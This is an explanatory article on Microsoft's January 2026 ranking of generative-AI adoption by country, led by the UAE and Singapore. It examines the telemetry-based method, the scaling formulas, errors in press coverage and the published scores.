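# Microsoft's January 2026 ranking of AI adoption by country and the lead of the United Arab Emirates and Singapore

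## What Microsoft published in January 2026

On 8 January 2026, Microsoft published *Global AI Adoption in 2025: A Widening Digital Divide*, which estimates the share of each country's working-age population that used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first at 64.0 percent, followed by Singapore at 60.9 percent and Norway at 46.4 percent. The global figure was 16.3 percent.

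Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code in answer to a request. The working-age population is everyone aged 15 to 64, including students, people looking for work and people who have retired early. Microsoft calls the spread of AI use through a population "AI diffusion" and the score it uses to rank countries "AI User Share".

Microsoft calculates the score from telemetry, the usage records that devices automatically send to the maker of their software. These records come mainly from Windows computers and show how many of their users visit the sites of AI services. Because many people use a phone or a Mac instead, or have no device, Microsoft adjusts each country's figure for its supply of computers and its mobile traffic. The result is an estimate, although Microsoft reports it to a tenth of a percent.

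The UAE's score rose from 59.4 percent in the first half of 2025 to 64.0 percent in the second, an increase of 4.6 percentage points, or nearly 8 percent relative to its starting level. Singapore's score rose by 2.3 points over the same period, so the UAE's lead over it widened from under one point to about three.

Because the score is a share, a country with few people can top the list. The United States ranks 24th with 28.3 percent but has far more AI users than the UAE and Singapore combined.

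The report pays more attention to the gap between the Global North and the Global South, which its subtitle mentions, than to the two leaders. Microsoft uses these terms for broadly richer and broadly poorer economies. In the North, 24.7 percent of the working-age population used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the South, and the gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year. Much of the rest of the report is about South Korea, which made the largest gain of any country, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot had spread in Africa and in countries where American services face restrictions.

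### Who produced it

The ranking comes from two groups at Microsoft: the AI Economy Institute, which publishes the reports, and the AI for Good Lab, a research group that produces the numbers. In its announcement of the first report, the *AI Diffusion Report*, Microsoft calls the institute its "flagship think tank". The company's *AI Economy Institute* page describes a network of outside scholars who work with Microsoft specialists on how AI changes work, education and productivity. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five members of the lab dated 4 November 2025, explains the method, and the January report refers readers to it for details.

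Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells an AI assistant, Copilot, and does business in the UAE, which tops the ranking. In *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace*, an article for the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, Ata mentions the company's partnerships with the UAE government and with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology firm, and adds that the AI for Good Lab itself has opened a branch in Abu Dhabi. None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated the figures. The count includes visits to rival services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as to Copilot, and the paper describes one procedure for all countries. The commercial interest is more of a concern when Microsoft praises particular governments' policies, because it is then interpreting its figures and one of those governments is its partner.

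Microsoft offers a dataset for download, but the underlying usage records are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can recompute a country's score from the raw data. Microsoft writes, "No single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception", but calls AI User Share the strongest cross-country measure available.

### The series of reports

The January report is the second of four. The first came out on 30 October 2025, according to Jones's article for the news site Semafor, *UAE, Singapore lead AI adoption globally* (2025). The third, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), went online on 7 May 2026, according to the publication record of Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Index* (2026). The fourth came out on 21 September 2026, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) covered its release the same day.

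| Report | Published | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Report | 30 October 2025 | First half of 2025 |
| Global AI Adoption in 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Second half of 2025 |
| Global AI Diffusion, first quarter | 7 May 2026 | January to March 2026 |
| Global AI Diffusion, second quarter | 21 September 2026 | April to June 2026 |

The UAE and Singapore hold the first two places in all four. By the September edition they had reached 73.3 and 64.3 percent, according to *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a Thai news item from RYT9.

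The first two reports cover half-years and the later two cover quarters, so a rise between the January and May editions took place over less time than an equal rise between the October and January editions. Microsoft is also inconsistent about the date a score refers to. It defines the measure as use "during the reported period", but describes the UAE's 64.0 percent as the level "at the end of 2025" and says South Korea's climb from the first half-year ranking to the second took "just three months". The speed of change between readings is therefore less clear than their order.

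The first report was wider in scope than its successors. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion*, a blog post introducing it, lists three indices:

- The AI Frontier Index is about who builds the most capable models. Only seven countries had a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Microsoft expressed the distances in time. China was less than six months behind the United States, and Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind.
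- The AI Infrastructure Index is about the capacity to run AI at scale, above all data centres. The United States and China together hosted 86 percent of the world's data centre capacity.
- The AI Diffusion Index is about use, and its measure is AI User Share.

The January report updates the diffusion index, the only one of the indexes that ranks countries by how many of their people use AI. Neither the UAE nor Singapore is among the seven countries on the frontier list, while the United States leads in models and infrastructure but ranks 24th in use. First place in the January ranking therefore reflects how widely people use AI, not how good a country is at building it. Ata blurs this distinction when she describes the leading group as nations that also "shape its development". Microsoft made nearly the opposite point when it announced the first report, saying that rapid adoption was possible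 "even without frontier-level model development or data centers".

### Misreadings in the press

Newspapers and trade sites have described the score in several ways that do not match its definition. Ata's article on the first report contains three of these descriptions, and most have reappeared in coverage of later editions.

Some of the confusion over whom the percentage covers comes from Microsoft's own wording. In the January report, the company defines AI diffusion as a share of "people worldwide", without mentioning age, and once describes the 16.3 percent as a share of "the world's population". Elsewhere, for the UAE, the United States and the Global North, it writes "working age population". The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* repeated the looser wording. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft*, an article on the same report, went further and defined AI User Share as "the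 percentage of an entire population using any generative AI product".

Microsoft's figures are shares of the population aged 15 to 64. Misra and colleagues use that base in the methods paper, and Microsoft added the age limits to its definition in the May edition. Shares of the whole population would be much lower. If two thirds of all people were between 15 and 64 and nobody outside that range used AI, one in six people of working age would be only one in nine of everybody. The true share of everybody is between the two, since some children and older people do use AI. Misra and colleagues defend leaving older people out by citing a Pew Research Center survey in which only 6 percent of US adults aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

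The phrase "working-age" has also led some writers to describe the figures as workplace use. Ata's headline has the UAE leading in AI adoption "in the workplace", and Jones writes of adoption rates in countries' "workforces". The Middle East AI News headline *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* repeats the error for the May figure, although the article correctly gives it as a share of the working-age population. Working age is an age bracket, so a student who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay counts, as does an unemployed person who uses it to draft a job application. Misra and colleagues chose this age group partly because, they say, people typically use computers and tablets for work or other productive tasks, but their calculation doesn't separate use at work from use at home.

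Microsoft estimated AI use from telemetry and did not question people. Ata writes that the company "surveyed AI diffusion across more than 30 countries". "Surveyed" may mean only "looked over", but readers will naturally picture a questionnaire. The first report drew on telemetry from "over 1 billion Windows devices", according to a passage quoted in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The methods paper covers 147 economies, and thirty is only the length of its table of leaders. People who answer a survey may forget or exaggerate what they do, but they can report their AI use on a phone. Telemetry from Windows computers does not depend on anyone's memory, but Microsoft has to estimate AI use on phones.

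The most consequential error is treating the figures as counts of daily use. Ata writes that 59.4 percent of the UAE's working-age population "uses AI tools daily", and MediaPost likewise presented the September edition as a count of "how many people use AI daily". Microsoft's definition requires only that a person used a generative AI product during the period, with no minimum amount. It includes both someone who tries a chatbot a few times in a quarter and someone who works with one all day. Jones's phrase, "on a monthly basis", is more accurate, since the methods paper uses monthly activity.

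A usage threshold in that paper may have contributed to the mistake. Misra and colleagues exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, which they describe as three minutes a day. The threshold applies to general computer use, not AI use, and is meant to remove people who hardly touch the computer and would lower the estimate.

Ata also reports that more than 1.2 billion people "are now using AI". Microsoft wrote in its first report that more than 1.2 billion people *have used* AI tools in less than three years. That figure counts everyone who ever tried one, so it isn't comparable to a score for a single half-year.

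Coverage has also misstated figures. A Chinese item on the September edition, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the quarterly growth in world use as 1 percent. Use rose from 17.8 to 18.8 percent, which is an increase of one percentage point, or nearly 6 percent. The mistake is easy to make because Microsoft's own tables show gains in percentage points with only a percent sign.

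The same item gives the UAE's score as 70.1 percent, while RYT9 gives 73.3. The lower figure comes from the May edition and does not fit the rest of the coverage. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the UAE's lead over Singapore grew. A score of 73.3 percent would widen that lead from 6.7 points in May to 9.0 in September, whereas 70.1 percent would narrow it.

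### Microsoft's explanation of the lead

Microsoft explains the order at the top of the ranking in one general sentence. It writes that the countries that continue to lead are those that "invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skilling, and government adoption", and gives the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain as examples. "Skilling" means teaching people to use AI, and "government adoption" means public bodies using it themselves.

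The January report does not test this claim. Microsoft does not measure how much or how early each country invested, and does not look for countries that invested early but ranked lower. Even if the claim is right about all six countries, it does not by itself explain why the UAE and Singapore are so far ahead of the other four. Those four score between 41.8 percent (Spain) and 46.4 percent (Norway), while Singapore is more than 14 points above Norway and the UAE is higher still. Early investment could explain that gap only if the UAE and Singapore had invested much more, or much earlier, than the others.

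Microsoft gives a fuller explanation for the UAE. In a passage headed "The UAE's Deliberate AI Strategy", it credits the country's early appointment of a minister for AI, its national strategy, its light regulation and its residents' trust in the technology. Singapore, three points behind, has no such passage. It appears in the tables, on the map and in sentences that list the leading countries, and Microsoft gives no reason for its score beyond the one it gives for all six.

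## How Microsoft calculates a country's score

Misra and colleagues summarise the method as a product of three quantities:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor)

Microsoft takes the share of its users who use AI directly from its own records. It estimates the supply of computers from those records and outside statistics, and takes the mobile factor from outside statistics on web traffic. The full calculation also includes two corrections that are not in the equation, one for people who withhold their data and one for people who use AI on both a computer and a phone.

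### Counting AI users on Windows computers

The calculation starts with Windows users who allow Microsoft to receive their diagnostic data. Misra and colleagues keep those with at least 90 minutes of usage in a month and calculate what percentage of them visited any of 19 AI services. The list includes the big general chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok, Meta.ai and Perplexity), the image generator Midjourney, the school tutor Khanmigo, and services aimed at particular countries, such as GigaChat in Russia, ERNIE Bot in China and CLOVA X in South Korea. It leaves out the AI summaries above search engine results, so someone who encounters AI only there does not count as a user.

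These 90 minutes are general computer use, and a single visit to a chatbot seems to be enough to count as using AI. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* mistakes the 90 minutes for time spent on AI services, and its complaint that Microsoft defines AI use too narrowly rests on that mistake.

The 90-minute rule raises the percentage, since people who barely use a computer rarely use AI on it. Suppose 100 people use Windows, 70 of them pass the threshold, and 28 of those 70 visit an AI service. Microsoft's figure is then 40 percent. If three of the 30 excluded people also visited one, the figure for all 100 would be 31 percent. The rule is reasonable because someone who barely uses a Windows computer may do most of their browsing on another device, and without the rule Microsoft would wrongly count that person as a non-user. But the next steps apply the 40 percent to everyone with a computer,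 including light users who don't use AI on any device.

AIport also argues that Microsoft's records place some domestic activity abroad, which lowers the score of the country where the person is. The same error would raise the score of the country where the activity is wrongly recorded. Misra and colleagues do not explain how they assign users to countries, so it is hard to say whether the error raises the scores of the UAE and Singapore, which are both regional business centres.

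### Correcting for people who withhold their data

Windows users can refuse to send diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own result with the global mean:

Adjusted share = γ × (α / ᾱ) + γ̄ × (ᾱ − α) / ᾱ

Here γ is the share of the country's observed Windows users who use AI, γ̄ is the global mean of that share, α is the country's opt-in rate and ᾱ is the average opt-in rate. Countries with an above-average opt-in rate keep their own γ.

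If the average opt-in rate is 60 percent and a country's rate is only 15 percent, the country's own records get a weight of one quarter and the global mean gets three quarters. If 40 percent of the country's observed users use AI and the global mean is 20 percent, the adjusted figure is 25 percent.

Microsoft presents this as a way to stabilise estimates from small or unrepresentative samples. It seems better suited to small samples, but in a country with five million Windows users, even a 10 percent opt-in rate leaves half a million people to observe, which is plenty. The more serious worry is that people who share their data differ from people who refuse, and mixing in data from the rest of the world does not correct for that.

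Under the formula, the blend lowers the score of any country with heavy AI use and few opt-ins. This could affect the gap between the two leaders and Norway, Ireland, France and Spain, which rank third to sixth. If few Windows users in those four countries opt in, actual use there may be well above the published scores. Microsoft does not publish opt-in rates by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the blend lowered any of the four scores, or whether it left the UAE's and Singapore's figures unchanged.

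### Scaling to the supply of computers

This percentage so far describes people who use a Windows computer. To extend it to the population, Misra and colleagues estimate how many computers and tablets the country has. They divide the number of Windows devices active in a month by Windows' share of the country's computers and tablets, which they take from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. For example, if a country has three million active Windows devices and Windows' share is 75 percent, the estimate is four million devices in total. If the country has five million people of working age, that is 0.8 devices per working-age person.

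The ratio can exceed 1, because some people have one computer at work and another at home. The authors therefore convert it into a device factor:

Device factor = (ratio − minimum) / (90th percentile − minimum) × 0.9 + 0.1

The minimum is the lowest ratio of any country, and the 90th percentile is the level that nine in ten countries are at or below. The country with the fewest computers per person gets a factor of 0.1, so its score doesn't drop to zero, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If the minimum is 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.85, the country with 0.8 devices per person gets 0.94.

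Several things follow from this formula that the paper does not discuss:

- The factor is relative. A country at the 90th percentile counts as if every working-age person had a computer, whatever the true number. In the example it has 0.85 devices per person, so at least 15 people in 100 have none, and more than that if some people own two.
- A country's factor can fall because other countries bought computers, even if nothing changed at home.
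- Richer countries have more computers, so this step by itself makes the score rise with income.
- The formula as printed has no upper limit. The authors call the 90th percentile a "cap", and presumably they set higher values to 1, but a literal reading would give a country with 1.2 devices per person a factor of 1.39.

Microsoft does not publish these factors, but those for the UAE and Singapore are probably at or near 1 because both countries are rich. If so, this step lowers their scores little or not at all, and the computer part of each score is roughly the share of active Windows users who use AI.

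In the January report, Microsoft also mentions an adjustment for internet penetration, but the formulas in the methods paper contain no such term. The paper uses internet access only to calculate a separate figure, the share of people online who use AI.

### Extending the estimate to phones

StatCounter also supplies the mobile ratio, which is a country's mobile web traffic divided by its desktop traffic. Misra and colleagues multiply the share of people who use AI on a computer by this ratio to estimate the share who use it on a phone. If 20 percent of people use AI on a computer and mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, they estimate that 30 percent use AI on a phone.

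They state two assumptions behind this step and concede that both are hard to validate. First, they assume that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as general web use. Second, they assume that people behave similarly on both and that the relationship stays stable over time.

Microsoft also assumes, without saying so, that the ratio of phone to computer page views in traffic statistics matches the ratio of phone users to computer users, which is what a score that counts people requires. Someone who opens three pages on a phone for every page on a computer produces a ratio of 3, but is still one person on each device. In a country where people browse constantly on their phones, the page ratio can be far higher than the user ratio.

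Semrush's *Top websites in the United Arab Emirates* (2025) allows a rough check of the assumption that AI use follows general web use. It estimates that in October 2025, computers accounted for 29 percent of the country's visits to google.com but 74 percent of its visits to chatgpt.com. The mobile ratio was therefore 2.4 for Google and less than 0.4 for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's website accounted for all AI use, general traffic would greatly exaggerate AI use on phones.

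The Semrush figures cover only websites, but many people use ChatGPT through its phone app. Leaving out apps can be very misleading. Computers account for 88 percent of visits to whatsapp.com, for example, although most people use WhatsApp through its phone app. The true ratio for ChatGPT must be higher than the website figures suggest, but we can't tell from them how much higher.

### Subtracting people who use both

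Adding the computer share to the phone share would double-count people who use AI on both. Misra and colleagues multiply the two shares to estimate this overlap, then subtract it from the sum. The estimate is correct if the two kinds of use are statistically independent, meaning that people who use AI on a computer are just as likely as other people to use it on a phone.

Let D be the share of working-age people who use AI on a computer, after the device factor, and let r be the mobile ratio. The phone share is then rD and the overlap is D × rD, which gives:

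Score = D + rD − rD²

Suppose, for illustration, that phones and computers carry equal traffic, so r = 1, and that D is 40 percent. Out of 100 people, 40 use AI on a computer and 40 use it on a phone. Under the formula's assumptions, 16 people do both, so the score is 40 + 40 − 16 = 64 percent, the same as the UAE's in the January ranking. The estimate from computers covers 40 of those 64 people, and the formula adds the other 24.

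The correct figure would be 40 percent if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, and 50 percent if three quarters of them did. Microsoft acknowledges in a footnote that people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, and says this could cause a "slight overestimation". The error could be large, because it grows as the real overlap moves further from what independence would predict. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work, for example, is likely to have the app on their phone.

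This error probably distorts countries' scores more than their ranking. With the same mobile ratio, a country where 8 percent of people use AI on a computer gets a score of 15 percent. If computer and mobile users overlapped completely, its score would fall to 8 percent, a loss of almost half, while the country with a score of 64 percent would lose a little over a third.

The mobile ratio can also affect the order. If r is 1.5 instead of 1, the same computer share of 40 percent gives a score of 76. The country gains 12 points with no increase in recorded AI use.

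Misra and colleagues also limit extreme ratios. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the average for its region, they use the regional average instead. The threshold corresponds roughly to the 90th percentile of countries. This rule makes a country's score drop suddenly when its ratio passes the limit. For example, in a region with an average ratio of 1.5, the limit is 2.7. A country there where 20 percent use AI on a computer would score 63 percent with a ratio just under the limit, but 44 percent with a ratio just over it.

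### The mobile ratio in the UAE and Singapore

Microsoft does not publish the ratios it used for the two leaders, and the figures available from other sources disagree widely.

MediaOne, a marketing agency, reports that phones produced 59.3 percent of Singapore's web traffic in July 2025 and desktop computers 39.5 percent, a ratio of 1.5. At that ratio, a score of 60.9 percent requires a computer share of about 30 percent. But Similarweb's *Singapore Mobile vs Desktop vs Tablet Traffic Market Share* (2025) reports that computers produced 58.7 percent of traffic in November 2025, which lowers the ratio to about 0.7 and raises the required computer share to 44 percent.

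The range is wider for the UAE. Global Media Insight's *UAE Internet Statistics 2024* (2024) gives two sets of figures for web traffic, one with phones at 75.3 percent and computers at 23.7, the other with phones at 72.8 percent and computers at 26.1. The phone-to-computer ratios are therefore 3.2 and 2.8, and a score of 64 percent requires a computer share of only 18 to 20 percent. A computer share of 40 percent, as in the earlier example, would be impossible at these ratios because the phone share would exceed 100 percent. An older measurement in Cloudflare's *Where is mobile traffic the most and least popular?* puts phones at 44 percent of the UAE's traffic, which lowers the ratio to about 0.8 and raises the required computer share to 45 percent.

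MobiLoud's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Mobile?* (2026) gives StatCounter's figures for some other countries. The table shows the results of the same formula for three of these countries for comparison.

| Country | Source of the ratio | Mobile ratio | January score (%) | Computer share needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Global Media Insight | 2.8 to 3.2 | 64.0 | 18 to 20 |
| UAE | Cloudflare | 0.8 | 64.0 | 45 |
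| Singapore | MediaOne | 1.5 | 60.9 | 30 |
| Singapore | Similarweb | 0.7 | 60.9 | 44 |
| France | MobiLoud | 1.2 | 44.0 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | MobiLoud | 1.3 | 38.9 | 19 |
| United States | MobiLoud | 1.0 | 28.3 | 15 |

The two agencies' figures put Singapore well ahead of the UAE in AI use on computers, the part of the score closest to what Microsoft observes. They also put France ahead of the UAE and the United Kingdom about level with it. On these figures, the UAE's first place would come from the phone step. The Cloudflare and Similarweb figures put the UAE and Singapore almost level, with high computer shares for both.

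None of this shows which inputs Microsoft used. The agencies do not name their trackers, the UAE figures date from 2024, and the StatCounter figures for France, the United Kingdom and the United States are from September 2026. The 1.8 rule may also have changed the UAE's ratio. It would apply to a ratio of 3.2 if the regional average were below about 1.8. MobiLoud's figures imply ratios of 2.3 for Saudi Arabia and 1.9 for Egypt, so the UAE may well have kept its own ratio. If Microsoft substituted an average of, say, 1.7, the UAE's computer share would be 29 percent, about the same as Singapore's on MediaOne's figures.

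The ratio also changes a lot from year to year. Global Media Insight reports traffic shares for the UAE that imply ratios of 1.5 in 2022, 1.8 in 2023 and 3.2 in 2024. If 20 percent of a country's people used AI on a computer in each of those years, the three ratios would give scores of 44, 49 and 71 percent. So the choice of year could affect the UAE's score more than any change in how people there used AI in the second half of 2025.

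StatCounter's world figures also fluctuate. In MobiLoud's table, phones had 63.1 percent of web traffic in June 2025, 49.0 percent in October and 59.1 percent in September 2026, giving ratios of 1.8, 1.0 and 1.5. A drop from 1.8 to 1.0 would cut most scores by about a quarter if computer use stayed the same. Microsoft's world score rose in the second half of 2025, so the company probably does not use the latest month's ratio. It may average ratios over a long period or keep using an old one. Misra and colleagues do not give the dates of the ratios they used.

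A high ratio also magnifies growth. With a ratio of 3.2, the UAE's 4.6-point rise in the January ranking corresponds to a 1.5-point increase in the computer share, while Singapore's 2.3-point rise, with a ratio of 1.5, corresponds to 1.4 points. If those ratios are close to the ones Microsoft used, AI use on computers grew by nearly the same amount in both countries, and the phone step produced most of the increase in the gap between them.

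### Periods and countries covered

Misra and colleagues average over data going back to late 2024 unless they state otherwise. This smooths out seasonal changes but makes the score lag where use is growing quickly. The lag is clearest for China, which scores 15.4 percent in the paper's full table. In a chart of three-month averages, China's share climbs from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. The authors use the 20 percent figure to call China the world's largest AI market, with more than 195 million users. At 15.4 percent, the number would be about 150 million. For the United States, where use was steady, the two methods give nearly the same result, with 26.3 percent in the table and about 25 percent in the chart.

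Microsoft dates its scores inconsistently, so it is unclear what period the UAE's rise from 59.4 to 64.0 percent reflects. If the January figures still average over all months since late 2024, they understate adoption at the end of 2025, and the rise understates the growth. If they cover only July to December, some of the rise comes from dropping the older and presumably lower months.

A country gets its own estimate only if it has enough monthly traffic and at least two million inhabitants. Where possible, Misra and colleagues group other countries with their neighbours. They leave out the rest, including Luxembourg, Iceland, Estonia, Malta and Bahrain. Hong Kong is also missing from the table, although it has more than seven million people, and they do not explain why. Several of these places are small, rich and urban, like Singapore or the UAE, so the ranking lacks some of the most likely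 competitors for the top of the list.

The authors defend the exclusions by pointing to a World Bank ranking based on ChatGPT visits per internet user. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis top that ranking, and the authors suspect that a few heavy users are responsible. Heavy users can distort a measure that counts visits, but they should distort AI User Share less because Microsoft counts people.

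Of the 147 economies in the table, 36 have no estimate of their own and receive a regional average. Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda all score 6.37 percent. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, shares a score of 8.71 percent with eleven other West African countries. The table doesn't show differences within these groups, and calculations that treat the averages as national data can be badly wrong. Dividing Uganda's regional average by the share of Ugandans who are online gives an AI share of 66 percent among connected people, compared with 59 percent for the UAE on the same basis. Microsoft has separate estimates for the UAE and Singapore, so this problem does not affect their scores directly.

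### The authors' defence and the published data

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their data overrepresent computers and people who use Microsoft's products. They assume that these people behave much like users of other systems, but write that this "may not always hold true". They also warn that their records are limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. They suggest adding data from companies that track phone apps or web traffic, such as Sensor Tower, Semrush and Similarweb. App data would help most, since it could replace the assumption that AI use on phones follows general web traffic.

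Microsoft's researchers first defend their method by arguing that telemetry is better than surveys, which rely on self-report and seldom cover many countries in the same way. This argument is strong for the computer part of the score but much weaker for the phone part.

Microsoft emphasises that it applies the same procedure to every country. This rules out special treatment for a favoured country, but it does not make the errors equal. The formula adds far more to the figure for a country with a mobile ratio of 3 than for one with a ratio of 1, and it blends in the global mean only where few people opt in.

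A third argument is that scaling up to phones does not change the trend on computers. This is true, and it supports using Microsoft's data to follow one country over time. For example, the sharp rise in China after DeepSeek's release was visible in the records within weeks. But the ranking compares countries after the scaling, and Microsoft does not publish the computer-only shares, so readers cannot see the figures that the scaling leaves unchanged.

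The authors check their results against one outside source, Google searches for "ChatGPT". They report exceptionally high search interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and take this as support for their finding of strong demand among people online in developing countries. Their own table only partly supports this. They estimate that 33 percent of connected people in Pakistan use AI, well above the 20 percent average they report for most countries, but only 12 percent in Sri Lanka and 16 percent in Peru. The check has no bearing on the UAE or Singapore.

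Microsoft publishes its final scores as a downloadable file on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The scores for the second half of 2025 also appear in Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The formulas and the list of 19 services are in the methods paper, and the working-age populations come mostly from the World Bank.

For each country, the following inputs remain unpublished:

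- the share of observed Windows users who use AI
- the opt-in rate
- the device ratio and the resulting factor
- the mobile ratio, and whether a regional average replaced it

All four are national totals or averages, so Microsoft could release them without exposing anyone's browsing records. With just the mobile ratio and the device factor, an outsider could work backwards from the UAE's 64.0 percent to the share of Windows users it is based on.

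## The ranking from first place to last

Microsoft ranks 147 economies in the January report, from the UAE at 64.0 percent to Cambodia at 5.1 percent. These are the top 30:

| Rank | Country | Second half of 2025 (%) | First half of 2025 (%) | Change (points) | Previous rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Arab Emirates | 64.0 | 59.4 | +4.6 | 1 |
| 2 | Singapore | 60.9 | 58.6 | +2.3 | 2 |
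| 3 | Norway | 46.4 | 45.3 | +1.1 | 3 |
| 4 | Ireland | 44.6 | 41.7 | +2.9 | 4 |
| 5 | France | 44.0 | 40.9 | +3.1 | 5 |
| 6 | Spain | 41.8 | 39.7 | +2.1 | 6 |
| 7 | New Zealand | 40.5 | 37.6 | +2.9 | 7 |
| 8 | Netherlands | 38.9 | 36.3 | +2.6 | 9 |
| 9 | United Kingdom | 38.9 | 36.4 | +2.5 | 8 |
| 10 | Qatar | 38.3 | 35.7 | +2.6 | 10 |
| 11 | Australia | 36.9 | 34.5 | +2.4 | 11 |
| 12 | Israel | 36.1 | 33.9 | +2.2 | 12 |
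| 13 | Belgium | 36.0 | 33.5 | +2.5 | 14 |
| 14 | Canada | 35.0 | 33.5 | +1.5 | 13 |
| 15 | Switzerland | 34.8 | 32.4 | +2.4 | 15 |
| 16 | Sweden | 33.3 | 31.2 | +2.1 | 16 |
| 17 | Austria | 31.4 | 29.1 | +2.3 | 17 |
| 18 | South Korea | 30.7 | 25.9 | +4.8 | 25 |
| 19 | Hungary | 29.8 | 27.9 | +1.9 | 18 |
| 20 | Denmark | 28.7 | 26.6 | +2.1 | 19 |
| 21 | Germany | 28.6 | 26.5 | +2.1 | 20 |
| 22 | Poland | 28.5 | 26.4 | +2.1 | 21 |
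| 23 | Taiwan | 28.4 | 26.4 | +2.0 | 22 |
| 24 | United States | 28.3 | 26.3 | +2.0 | 23 |
| 25 | Czech Republic | 27.8 | 26.0 | +1.8 | 24 |
| 26 | Italy | 27.8 | 25.8 | +2.0 | 26 |
| 27 | Bulgaria | 27.3 | 25.4 | +1.9 | 28 |
| 28 | Finland | 27.3 | 25.6 | +1.7 | 27 |
| 29 | Jordan | 27.0 | 25.4 | +1.6 | 29 |
| 30 | Costa Rica | 26.5 | 25.1 | +1.4 | 30 |

The changes are differences between the published scores. Microsoft's own figures sometimes differ by a tenth of a point, presumably because of rounding.

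The UAE and Singapore are far ahead of the other countries in the ranking. Singapore leads Norway, the next country, by 14.5 points, which is by far the largest gap between consecutive countries. Below Norway, no two consecutive countries are more than 2.2 points apart, and Austria, 14 places below Norway, is another 14.5 points lower. Some of the small, rich places that Microsoft leaves out might fall between Singapore and Norway.

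Further down, many ranks depend on tiny differences. Only 0.4 points separate Denmark in 20th place from the United States in 24th. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom are tied at 38.9 percent. Microsoft wrote in the January report that the Netherlands had passed the United Kingdom, but it listed the United Kingdom first when it reprinted the same scores in May.

The order was stable because most countries' scores rose by similar amounts. Apart from the UAE and South Korea, every country in the top 30 gained between 1.1 and 3.1 points, so few could overtake a neighbour. Microsoft also wrote that the stable order shows "how saturated the top of the list has become", but the UAE gained another 9.3 points in the next two editions, so its score still had room to rise.

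### The middle and the bottom

Of the 147 economies, 18 score above 30 percent and 55 score below 10 percent. The median is 13.4 percent, the score of both Gabon and Egypt.

Japan scores 19.1 percent, the same as Greece and Kuwait and less than Vietnam (23.5) or Jamaica (22.1). China is 61st with 16.3 percent, exactly the world figure, and India is just below it with 15.7. The two countries have more than a third of the world's people, so the world figure is bound to be close to theirs.

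China's score may well be too low. Microsoft's records there are incomplete, and the list of 19 services that Our World in Data reproduces omits Doubao, a popular chatbot from TikTok's creator, ByteDance. Someone in China who uses only Doubao counts as a non-user. In Microsoft's table for the first quarter of 2026, China gained 0.1 points, the smallest rise of any economy.

Russia is 119th with 8.0 percent, another figure that Our World in Data marks as especially uncertain. Ukraine scores 9.0 percent. Ukraine and Jamaica were the only economies whose scores fell in the second half of 2025, each by 0.1 percentage points.

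Cambodia is last at 5.1 percent of working-age people, while neighbouring Vietnam has more than four times that share. Just above Cambodia, Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan share a regional average of 5.6 percent. Exact places mean little in this part of the table. The twelve West African countries that share an average of 9.3 percent are listed alphabetically in places 97 to 108, so Benin is eleven places above Togo with the same figure.

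### The two leaders over four editions

Two press reports supply most of the figures for the September 2026 edition. RYT9 lists the top ten, and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan adds scores for several lower-ranked countries in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (البيان, 2026). Both give the UAE 73.3 percent, as does the newspaper Al Ittihad in *مايكروسوفت* (الاتحاد, 2026). The 70.1 percent in 凤凰网 is the outdated May figure.

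| Period | UAE (%) | Singapore (%) | UAE's lead (points) | Third place (%) | World (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 0.8 | Norway, 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0 | 60.9 | 3.1 | Norway, 46.4 | 16.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 6.7 | Norway, 48.6 | 17.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3 | 64.3 | 9.0 | Ireland, 49.9 | 18.8 |

The September edition appears to be the latest, since a press release of 15 November, IT Business Net's *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026), still cites it. The release first gives 73.3 percent as the third-quarter figure and later, correctly, as the second-quarter figure.

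The UAE and Singapore were almost level in the first edition, but a year later the UAE was 9.0 points ahead. Its score was already very high and still grew by 23 percent, almost as much as the world's, which grew by 25 percent. The gap widened because Singapore's score grew by only 10 percent.

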